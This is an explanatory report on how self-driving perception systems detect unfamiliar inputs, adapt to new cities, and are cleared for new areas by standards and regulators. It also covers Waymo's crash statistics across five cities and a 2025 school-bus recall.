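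### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors use the perception model's own output. A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A basic monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. The conversion uses only the differences between logits, so logits of (8, 6, 6) and (2, 0, 0) both give a highest probability of 79%. The energy score also depends on their overall level:

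E = −ln Σ exp(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i. The energies are −8.2 and −2.2, and the higher value suggests a less familiar input.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. If half the models are certain that an object is a car and half are certain that it is a truck, their average prediction is 50/50, the same as if every model were undecided. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) distinguishes a model's lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the image. To separate the two, a monitor can calculate the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference, which indicates lack of knowledge, is 0.69 for the divided ensemble and 0 for the undecided one.

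A third approach measures how far the model's internal features are from those it produces on the training data. Winter, Wawrzyński and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Diversity-Aware Domain Adaptation for 3D Object detection*, turn the features of each detected object into a pattern of ones and zeros, with ones marking the strongest activations. The score is the number of positions at which this pattern differs from the closest training pattern. For example, 101100 and 100110 differ in two positions.

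Anomaly segmentation scores each part of an image, so it can show where the unfamiliar object is. PixOOD, a method of this kind, compares small image patches with each known class:

s = 1 − max F_c

F_c is the share of training patches from class c that fit the class no better than the new patch does. If a patch fits "road" at least as well as 30% of the road training patches, and F_c is lower for every other class, its anomaly score is 0.7. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) instead outlines the road and looks for gaps in its surface. It then uses CLIP, which matches images with text, to discard gaps that contain familiar objects such as cars.

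A vehicle can also compare its sensors with each other and with a map. If lidar detects a solid object where the camera model detects empty road, at least one of them is wrong. The vehicle might also measure the distance between two position estimates and flag a problem when it exceeds a threshold set above the normal measurement error. These checks need independent sources of the same information, so lidar cannot confirm the colour of a traffic light. A disagreement with an old map may only mean that the map is out of date.

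All these scores need a threshold, which engineers usually set using familiar data because they cannot collect examples of every unfamiliar condition. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. If each of the four cut-offs excludes 1% of the training images, together they exclude up to 4%. In a test on new runways, the monitor rejected some images that the runway detector had handled correctly, and these made up 15% of all images. The researchers had removed landing approaches outside the operational design domain (ODD) from the training set, but the test included them.

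Researchers commonly compare monitors using two measures. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

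### Strange objects on the road

The best methods now score very well on benchmarks for detecting unexpected road obstacles. The table shows results, in per cent, that Shoeb and colleagues collected for two of them. AP here measures how well a method ranks obstacle pixels above ordinary ones.

| Method | Obstacle Track AP | Obstacle Track FPR95 | LostAndFound AP | LostAndFound FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
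| RbA, trained with example outliers | 95.1 | 0.08 | 79.3 | 22.6 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.3 | 85.1 | 4.5 |
| Highest class probability | 15.7 | 16.6 | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| Ensemble | 1.1 | 77.2 | 2.9 | 82.0 |

RbA flags pixels that do not match any known class. Its training included objects from other datasets, a technique called outlier exposure. This can help a great deal, but it lowered RbA's accuracy on ordinary classes by 2.5 points in Shoeb and colleagues' tests. It also makes it less clear that the test measures detection of unknown objects.

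Later scores are even higher. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 93.1% and an FPR95 of 0.06% on the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes, another benchmark. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 98.7% on the part of Fishyscapes with artificially inserted objects. But the benchmarks cover few kinds of obstacle. The Obstacle Track contains only 31 distinct obstacles, and Shoeb and colleagues consider the existing benchmarks saturated.

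The usual tests also score only the road area. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) reports one monitor's scores on LostAndFound for both the road area and the full image. On the road area alone, AP was 87.5% and FPR95 was 1.8%. On the full image, AP fell to 0.2% and FPR95 rose to 70.5%, because the monitor raised many false alarms on buildings, plants and other surroundings. A car can ignore those areas if it knows where the road is, but finding the road is itself a perception task that may fail in a new place.

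De Martino and colleagues also made PixOOD fast enough for a car, processing 75 images a second on an embedded computer. They reached that speed with images 640 pixels wide, while the LostAndFound scores came from images 2,048 pixels wide. PixOOD may miss small obstacles in the smaller images that it would find in the larger ones.

### New cities and bad weather

Monitors that score the whole image can easily tell some geographic regions apart. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* used large pretrained vision models to extract features from German street images and modelled their distribution. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, its best monitor flagged essentially all Indian street images. It also flagged 96% of images with real snow, but only 65% of those with real rain and 64% of those with light artificial fog. In this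 study, FPR95 means the share of unfamiliar images accepted at this threshold, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

The Indian result does not show that the monitor recognised differences relevant to driving, since the datasets may also differ in their cameras and image processing.

Detecting a new place from road users' movements is harder. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) trained a model to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half. Their unfamiliarity score measures how strongly the model's internal values would have to change to reduce the prediction error. In a test with unseen cities and weather, the score's AUROC was 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method and about 52% for ensembles. An AUROC of 71.0% means that when one familiar and one unfamiliar scene are compared, the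 familiar one gets the higher score about three times in ten.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. At 10 frames a second, it examines 36,000 frames an hour. If 0.1% are unfamiliar, an hour brings:

- 36 unfamiliar frames, of which it catches about 34
- 35,964 familiar frames, of which it flags about 1,800

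Only 34 of roughly 1,830 alarms (1.9%) are true. To make half the alarms true without missing more unfamiliar frames, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%.

Even the tiny pixel error rates on obstacle benchmarks can cause false alarms. If the road fills a third of a 2,048 by 1,024 image, it covers about 700,000 pixels, so a false-positive rate of 0.06% means about 420 wrongly flagged pixels per frame. Whether they cause a false alarm depends on whether they are scattered or form something that looks like an obstacle.

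Pooling frames can help. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only if it flags at least 5 frames out of 10. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of a false alarm in a familiar one-second window would be

Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10

or about 0.0064%. With 3,600 separate windows an hour, this gives about one false alarm every four hours. The monitor would still catch nearly every unfamiliar event that filled a whole window, but it would usually miss one that appeared in a single frame.

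But successive frames are far from independent. A strange shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. If the 1,800 false alarms came in unbroken runs of 20 frames, or two seconds each, they would form 90 episodes an hour, and the five-frame rule would remove none of them.

For averaged scores, a simple formula shows the same limit. If every pair of n frames has correlation ρ, they provide about as much information as

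n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With ten frames and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 1.2, so pooling adds very little.

Longer tests are better suited to detecting lasting changes of region or weather. Hodge and colleagues argue that monitoring must detect both individual unfamiliar inputs and shifts that appear only across many inputs. Suppose a monitor normally flags 5% of frames but flags 15% in a new city. If 100 seconds of driving contain 50 effectively independent frames, the flagged share would normally vary with a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. The increase is more than three times that, which is strong evidence of a change. But this test takes too long to warn of immediate hazards, such as a mattress just ahead.

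### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors. If a perception model makes an error on 2% of familiar frames and 50% of unfamiliar ones, the hour in the earlier example contains about 719 errors on familiar frames and 18 on unfamiliar ones. Flagging every unfamiliar frame would catch only 2.4% of the errors, although those errors might be unusually dangerous.

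Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, using small photographs rather than driving images. They simulated a perfect novelty detector by correctly labelling every image for it as familiar or unfamiliar. In most tests with new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. The classifier also got some unfamiliar images right. In one brightness test, it was right on 80% of the altered images, so rejecting them all would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

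Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs. Developers can also train a monitor for that purpose, as in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024), where a second model learns to predict the first one's mistakes. The results from *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models* also support separating the detection of unfamiliar images from the detection of wrong outputs. The monitor recognised Indian images almost perfectly, but its score was only a modest guide to where the segmentation model would fail. Keeping only the quarter of Indian images most similar to the German ones raised the model's mean IoU only from 43.6% to 49.4%.

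Dario and colleagues compared both approaches on their runway detector. Their error monitor learned the range of internal features that accompanied correct detections and raised an alarm when features fell outside that range. The table shows percentages of all test images.

| Monitor | Errors not caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD check | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unusual image properties | 16.1 | 15.0 |
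| Error monitor | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The error monitor caught about as many errors as each of the other two monitors, with less than half as many false alarms. Together, the three caught more because they found different errors, but they also rejected about 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly (31.1 out of 79.8).

Error prediction can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, because the monitor also learns from familiar data. When the researchers added heavy noise to the images, the error monitor missed errors in 77% of them. The monitor of image properties missed none, but only because it rejected every image. A practical system therefore probably needs both kinds of monitor, and developers need to report how many correct outputs are rejected as well as how many errors are caught.

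### What should the car do after an alarm?

**Slowing down** is the mildest response. Cutting speed from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour reduces braking distance by 64%. But if the car slowed down this much for ten seconds in each of the 90 false episodes above, it would lose about six minutes in every hour. Unexpected braking can also surprise the driver behind.

The car can hand over control only if someone in it can drive, and the handover takes time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 278 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to take over, still relying on the perception system that caused the alarm. Drivers may also learn to ignore requests to take over if false alarms are frequent.

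**Stopping** limits the harm from further perception errors, but a stationary car can block traffic or be hit from behind. The car may also need its perception system to find a safe place to stop. A car that stopped for all 90 false episodes would be almost unusable.

A vehicle can ask a remote assistant to interpret the scene, but this requires a network connection and an available assistant. If a car mistook familiar conditions for unfamiliar ones 90 times an hour, and each request took 30 seconds, it would use 45 minutes of an assistant's time for every hour it drove.

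A car could use a lower threshold for slowing down than for stopping, and require a second sensor to confirm the problem before taking a disruptive action. Shoeb and colleagues note that different objects, such as an animal and lost cargo, call for different responses, and that there has been little research on how these alarms should affect planning.

Alarms that are too unreliable to justify braking can still be useful after the drive. Winter and colleagues use their distance score to help choose which frames from a new region people should label for retraining the detector.

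## How well can a perception system be adapted to a new place?

Ten labelled scenes from a new place can restore most of a lidar detector's accuracy on cars. Methods that use only unlabelled recordings usually restore less. Adapting a model while the car drives has reversed less than half of the increase in collisions along planned paths. An adapted model may also do much worse than before in the place where it was first trained.

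To compare methods, researchers often report the share of the gap that each one closes:

(adapted score − unadapted score) / (local score − unadapted score)

The local score comes from a model trained in the target domain. If an imported detector scores 30 before adaptation and 60 after, and a local detector scores 70, adaptation has closed 75% of the gap.

### Labelling a few local scenes

Winter and colleagues took lidar detectors trained on one dataset and trained them further on a few labelled frames (single lidar scans) from a second. The table gives 3D AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7. CMT, from 2024, is the best of the methods they compared that use no labels from the second dataset.

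| Transfer | Unadapted | CMT, no labels | 10 labelled frames | 100 labelled frames | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to KITTI | 37.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 29.2 | 74.5 | 79.2 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 19.2 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 35.5 |

Ten frames closed 86% and 90% of the gap on KITTI, but only 64% on nuScenes, where the point clouds are much sparser.

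The researchers chose the frames from the detector's own activations. They first ran the unadapted detector on all the target recordings. Each detected object received the distance score described in the previous section, which counts how many positions of its activation pattern differ from the closest training pattern. They then calculated the entropy of the scores in each frame:

H = −Σ π(k) ln π(k)

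Here π(k) is the share of the frame's objects with distance k. Four cars that all have distance 3 give an entropy of 0, while four cars with distances 3, 8, 15 and 22 give 1.39. High entropy marks a frame that mixes familiar and unfamiliar objects. The method repeatedly picks, from the frames with the highest entropy, one that differs from those already chosen, to avoid labelling the same queue of cars twice.

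This selection added 2.1 points with ten frames in the transfer from Waymo to nuScenes, but less than 0.5 with 100 or more. Most of the overall improvement came from further training on the labelled frames, rescaling the cars in the source data to local sizes and matching the density of the two lidars' point clouds. The 2.1-point gain may be partly due to chance. With a different detector, three random sets of ten frames scored 9.5, 12.0 and 12.4 on the same transfer, a wider spread than the gain from selection.

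The labelled frames also correct differences unrelated to geography. Waymo's boxes include a car's side mirrors, while those in KITTI and nuScenes leave them out. This probably helps explain why Waymo's labelled cars are wider than the cars Americans buy.

Cars are also an easy case because they appear in almost every frame. If a local vehicle type appears in 2% of frames, there is an 82% chance that ten random frames will contain none, and a 13% chance that 100 frames will. For pedestrians, ten nuScenes frames raised a Waymo detector's AP at the 0.5 threshold from 6.3 to at most 14.4, while a local detector scored 22.5. But on KITTI the adapted Waymo detector scored 52.8 and the local one 34.4, perhaps because Waymo's pedestrians are more varied.

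### What the detector forgets

Training a model on a new place can overwrite what it learned in the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To check for this, Winter and colleagues gave a detector called TED ordinary further training on ten frames from a new place, then tested it on its original datasets.

| Trained on | Ten frames from | Original dataset, AP at 0.5 | Original dataset, AP at 0.7 |
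|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Waymo | 96.8 → 94.0 | 88.0 → 51.8 |
| KITTI | nuScenes | 96.8 → 86.8 | 88.0 → 17.7 |
| Waymo | KITTI | 78.7 → 57.3 | 67.2 → 17.6 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 78.7 → 13.8 | 67.2 → 5.7 |

In the first row, the detector still finds nearly all the German cars but draws less accurate boxes around them. In the last row, it has lost most of its ability to detect cars in Waymo's data.

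Mixing old and new data helps only partly. When the researchers trained the Waymo detector on ten frames from each of the three datasets, including Waymo, its Waymo score at the 0.7 threshold was 35.3, about half the original. They also tried a penalty for moving the model's weights away from their original values:

Ω(w) = α‖w − w₀‖²

Here w₀ contains the original weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty often improved results in the target domain, raising the KITTI detector's nuScenes score from 14.4 to 20.2. The forgetting figures come from training without the penalty, so they do not measure how well it preserves performance in the source domain.

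Winter and colleagues conclude that a company should adapt its detector separately for each region. A car that crosses between regions would then have to switch models at the right moment, and a positioning or software error could leave it using the wrong one.

### Letting the detector label its own recordings

Unlabelled recordings are much cheaper than labelled ones, because a company can collect them just by driving. Self-training turns them into training data in three steps:

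1. **Predict.** Run the imported detector on the local recordings.
2. **Select.** Keep its most reliable predictions as if they were correct labels, known as pseudo-labels.
3. **Retrain.** Train the detector on them, then repeat with the improved detector.

*ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) was an influential early version for lidar. Class confidence is a poor guide to box accuracy, so *ST3D* also trained the detector to estimate each box's IoU. Boxes with an estimate of at least 0.6 became pseudo-labels. The method ignored the areas of boxes between 0.25 and 0.6 during training and treated anything lower as background. It also stored boxes from earlier rounds, so it did not discard a box the first time it disappeared.

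| Transfer | Unadapted | ST3D | Trained locally | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 27.5 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 75% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 17.9 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 65% |
| Waymo to Lyft | 54.3 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 34% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 17.2 | 20.2 | 34.9 | 17% |

Self-training can reinforce mistakes. If a detector trained on Waymo data draws every small German car 30 centimetres too wide, its pseudo-labels will have the same error, and retraining on them teaches it to repeat that error. To reduce this bias, Yang and colleagues randomly enlarged and shrank the cars in the Waymo data before the first round. This step alone raised the KITTI score from 27.5 to 54.7, without using any KITTI data. Self-training then added 7 points. Without the random scaling, self-training reached only 34.8.

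Missed objects cause a similar problem. If the detector gives auto-rickshaws very low confidence, or no box at all, the next round trains it to treat them as background. A lower confidence threshold would admit more of them, but also more false detections. A version of *ST3D* that also used KITTI's average car size scored 68.0 with a threshold of 0.25 and 73.4 with a threshold of 0.6. At 0.7, it scored only 66.2 because too few examples remained.

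Later methods try to reduce the effect of bad pseudo-labels. *ST3D++* (2021) uses correctly labelled source data during self-training. *STAL3D* (2024) also makes the features of the two domains more alike, so that fewer errors build up between rounds. Self-training and related methods still dominate work on transfer between driving datasets, according to *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026). But CMT's scores in the first table suggest that, for cars, labelling ten frames is a better use of a small budget than refining the pseudo-labels.

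Driving behaviour can be adapted without local recordings of other drivers. NOMAD, the map-based method of Wang and colleagues, also improved policies moved from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh.

### Making Singapore look like Boston

A developer can also use unlabelled recordings to generate training images. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with labelled scenes from Singapore and projected their lane lines and object boxes into each camera's view. An image generator then filled in these outlines, guided by a vision-language model's descriptions of Boston video. The objects stayed in the same places, so the original labels still applied. The researchers trained models first on the generated images and then on the real Singapore data.

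The models were tested on CityTransfer-Bench, which uses all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes for training and the Boston scenes for testing. Using one dataset for both cities largely avoids differences in sensors and labelling.

| Score in Boston | Trained in Singapore | With CityGen | Trained on both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, mAP | 10.18 | 13.06 | 16.45 |
| Segmentation, mean IoU | 43.5 | 50.8 | 76.0 |
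| Planning, average position error (m) | 1.045 | 0.984 | 0.871 |
| Planning, collision rate | 0.442% | 0.350% | 0.373% |

CityGen closed 46% of the gap to the model trained on both cities in detection, leaving a difference of 3.4 points. It closed only 23% of the gap in segmentation, which here means drawing an overhead map of the surroundings. One likely reason is that the generated scenes have Boston's appearance but Singapore's road layouts, including left-hand traffic.

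The model trained on both cities also had more than twice as much real data (28,130 samples compared with 12,435), so some of its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than from having seen Boston.

Generated images do not always improve detection. Images from two other generators made detection slightly worse than training on Singapore alone, while ordinary image augmentation raised the detection score to 11.39. When CityGen used descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston, the score reached 11.24, so roughly 1.8 points of its 2.9-point gain depended on the Boston descriptions.

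### Adapting while the car drives

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, with no labels and no recordings collected in advance. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, developed a method that updates the model from two signals:

- **Confidence.** The method changes the model to make its object scores more decisive. For a score q, it reduces the entropy −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Moving a score from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.20, whether or not the object is real.
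- **Consistency.** The method compares the position that the previous plan predicted for the car with the position the car actually reached.

The method then limits how far each parameter can move from a running average of its recent values. It keeps the update only if the updated model would have predicted the car's latest position more accurately. In SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, the method adjusts 7,680 of 86 million parameters and takes about 18 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre processor.

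The researchers trained SparseDrive only on Boston data and tested it in three Singapore districts. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit something in the recorded scene.

| Area | Collision rate before | Collision rate after | Position error before (m) | Position error after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.01% | – | 0.61 | – |
| Holland Village | 0.51% | 0.47% | 1.32 | 1.25 |
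| One-North | 0.45% | 0.25% | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Queenstown | 0.10% | 0.06% | 1.08 | 0.98 |

Adaptation removed 8% of the increase in collisions in Holland Village, the worst district, and about 45% in the other two. The increase is measured from the Boston score, so it also includes any difference in how hard the cities are to drive in. The number of collisions is also small. Queenstown's improvement of 0.04 percentage points would be fewer than 14 frames even across all 34,149 training and validation frames in nuScenes.

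A more serious reason to doubt that the result would carry over to a driverless car is that a human driver in Singapore controlled the car in these recordings. The consistency signal therefore gave the model a continuous example of competent local driving. A driverless car would mostly compare its plan with its own attempt to follow it. If it planned to enter the wrong lane and did so, the signal would show almost no error.

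Fang and colleagues also tested five models in a simulator where the car followed each model's plans. Adaptation improved the overall driving score of all five, raising one from 68.6 to 74.2. But the test added noise to the camera images instead of moving the models to a new city, and it covered only ten routes. Where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score.

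Adaptation can also make driving worse. In a test with noisy images, SparseDrive's position error rose during one part of the scenes when the researchers removed the limits and checks on updates. Even the full method made results worse in some scenes. The researchers leave open when a car should start, pause or resume adapting.

### Changing a model after approval

If a car adapts as it drives, its perception model is no longer the one the developer tested. Two cars that leave the factory with the same software may behave differently after a day on different roads. As with any retrained software, the developer cannot count on earlier test results for either car.

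The limits in Fang and colleagues' method do not fully solve this problem. Each parameter must stay within 0.005 of a running average, but the average moves by up to a fifth of that distance after each update. If every update passed the check and moved a parameter in the same direction, the average could shift by 0.001 per frame. That adds up to only 0.04 over a 40-frame scene, but 7.2 over an hour at two frames a second, which is a very large change for scale parameters that usually start training at 1. Fang and colleagues avoided such drift by resetting the model after every scene.

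The check also measures only how well the model predicts the car's last movement, not whether the updated model can still detect a child at the roadside. And because the method deliberately raises confidence, a run-time monitor that relies on low confidence to detect unfamiliar objects could miss them.

A developer could reduce these risks by resetting the car to its approved weights at fixed intervals and logging every change. At four bytes per parameter, a snapshot of SparseDrive's adjusted parameters takes about 31 kilobytes, so investigators could reconstruct the model that was running before a crash. A more cautious developer would use the car only to collect recordings, then adapt the model elsewhere and test the new version before releasing it. The car then couldn't respond immediately to a new place.

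### Can more varied training make adaptation unnecessary?

A model trained on enough regions might need no data from the next one. It might also avoid forgetting, because it would learn all its regions together. In *Towards Universal LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection by Multi-Domain Knowledge Transfer*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2023) converted data from Waymo, KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE to a common format and trained one detector on all four. It did better than most detectors trained for a single dataset, even when tested on that dataset.

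This is good evidence that a single model can serve several known regions, but weaker evidence that it can serve new ones, because it had trained on data from all four datasets. The model also had more training data than any of its rivals. The combined training set included only one in 20 Waymo frames and one in five nuScenes frames, so it was about three to six times as large as each separate set.

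Adding training data from more regions does not always help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *One for All* that large differences between datasets can make them interfere with each other during training. *Uni2Det* (2024) reports that the *Uni3D* (2023) detector, trained jointly on Waymo and nuScenes, did worse on Waymo than a detector trained on Waymo alone. *Uni2Det*'s detector did better than *Uni3D*'s on every combination of datasets tested, so the training method matters as well as the variety of data.

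The best evidence that diverse training data helps comes from simpler tasks, such as the sign classifiers that stayed about 90% accurate on regions left out of their worldwide training data. There is little similar evidence for complete driving models. *SUV* (2026) describes a model that generates video of the next few seconds while planning the car's path. Without adaptation, its plans for two private recordings from outside the public benchmarks differed from the human driver's path by an average of 8 and 15 centimetres over four seconds. Both plans were accurate, but two successes are too few to show that the model is reliable. By the earlier calculation for rare failures, its failure rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

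A company's successful drive in a new country is also weak evidence, on its own, that large-scale training has made local adaptation unnecessary. The company would need to report how far its cars drove, how often people intervened, and how much local data the model was trained on. Without the last figure, readers couldn't distinguish a model that worked without local data from one that had trained on the country's roads.

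## How is a system cleared for a new area, and what has happened there?

An operator clears its software for a new city mainly through supervised driving, simulation and a written safety argument, which a regulator may review. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all five cities for which it publishes comparisons. But its cars have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo corrected these failures only after its cars were in service.

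### From the first map to the first passenger

Waymo enters a city in stages. Employees first drive its cars by hand to record a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. The software then drives with a trained employee behind the wheel, while engineers compare its behaviour with its record in earlier cities and replay difficult scenes in simulation. Next, the cars drive without that employee, usually with only Waymo staff as passengers. Finally, the company offers rides to the public in a limited area, then adds streets, hours and types of road.

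Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers. Freeway rides came later, and Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) lists them only in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It also describes plans for early work in more than 20 further cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo.

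Wayve, a British company, and Tesla rely much less on detailed maps. Their models work out the lanes from sensor data, and ordinary navigation supplies the route. This removes the mapping stage, but supervised local driving is still necessary. And if the map doesn't store a local detail such as the hours of a bus lane, the car has to read the sign correctly every time.

Whichever method a company uses, comparison with earlier cities shows whether the software handles familiar situations as well as before, but gives little information about situations that those cities did not contain.

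### What the safety standards require

Four standards deal with different parts of this problem, but none sets a mileage or failure rate at which a car is ready for a new city.

**ISO 34503** sets common terms for describing an operational design domain (ODD). It divides the conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; the environment, including weather, light and connectivity; and moving road users. A company taking an American system to London could use it to list how conditions there differ.

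**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a car whose sensors and computers all work may still drive into flood water because its designers did not specify the right response. The standard uses the term "triggering conditions" for the circumstances that set off such behaviour. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires developers to reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones. A new city can add unknown scenarios even if the software stays the same.

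**UL 4600** concerns the safety case, a structured argument that links claims about safety to evidence. If the evidence for a claim that the car stops for school buses comes from Phoenix, the developer has to justify using that evidence for Atlanta. The standard also calls for measurements during operation that would reveal a false claim.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, applies to the AI components. It covers how training data are collected and checked, including whether they represent the conditions of use, and how models are monitored after release. For example, a developer applying the standard before a launch in India would have reason to question a perception model trained without auto-rickshaws.

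### Who gives permission?

California's new rules of April 2026 require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. For cars, a first driverless testing permit requires 50,000 supervised miles on public roads throughout the operational design domain (ODD). Extending that permit to a new area requires a new application and at least 25,000 miles, according to the California DMV. The same requirements apply to adding a new type of road, extending operating hours or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

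Driving 25,000 miles without an injury crash is almost no evidence that a system drives safely. Waymo estimates that human drivers are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in its cities. At that rate, an average driver would have only a 9% chance of an injury crash in 25,000 miles.

Much therefore depends on the manufacturer's documents. It must describe the weather, traffic and roads its vehicles cannot handle reliably, and how the vehicles stop safely when they meet such conditions. It must certify that the software is designed to obey state law and local ordinances. It must also submit a safety case, which may explain how testing covers known and unknown unsafe scenarios, an approach similar to that of ISO 21448. Local authorities receive a list of the roads and a start date, but the testing rules do not require their consent.

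Under rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can now restrict a company's area, hours, fleet size or operation in bad weather after launch. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% fleet cut with the robotaxi company Cruise. However, new software is not on the list of changes that require a new driverless testing application. The DMV is phasing in some provisions of the new rules.

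The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is in force. Under it, an approval authority assesses a vehicle against the ODD its manufacturer declares. Each member state still decides where such vehicles may operate, so an approved vehicle is not automatically allowed in every European city.

The United Nations rules of June 2026 also rely on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reporting from vehicles in service. Countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so this one could not apply before the end of December 2026. A parallel text covers countries such as the United States, which must write it into national law before it applies.

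### Crash rates in five cities

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault. The 95% intervals assume, as Waymo does, that the crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Difference |
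|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.74 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 0.50–0.87 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 0.66–1.12 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 0.26–0.93 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 0.33–1.67 | 6.44 | −87% |

Every interval lies well below the human benchmark. The benchmark is also uncertain, mostly because Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of human injury crashes it assumes go unreported. But even without this adjustment, the Los Angeles benchmark would be about 1.69, still above the top of Waymo's interval there.

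The percentages are a poor guide to how well the software transfers between cities. Most of the gap between San Francisco's 90% and Los Angeles's 65% comes from differences in the human benchmark. That benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates vary much less. If Waymo's true rate were the same in all five cities, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five. Waymo's rates are not clearly higher in the newest cities, Austin and Atlanta, though Atlanta's true rate could be more than double the average.

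Serious injuries are rarer and harder to compare. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. It had none in Austin or Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 3.6 and 1.9 over the same distances. Even at the human crash rate, a fleet in Atlanta would have a 15% chance of recording no such crash in 8.6 million miles.

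IIHS's own comparison also found a large advantage for Waymo, but ranked the cities differently. It used 64 driverless Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo counts only injury crashes in the table above, and weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These choices probably explain some of the disagreement over San Francisco. The two comparisons nearly match on injury crashes overall, at 81% and 82% fewer.

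### Passing stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but then illegally drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator. The company's software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove off to clear the way.

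The software had therefore reacted to the bus but applied the wrong priority. A software update introduced the fault after service had opened in both Austin and Atlanta, so geography was not the main cause. A check made only when a company enters a city would have come too early to find it.

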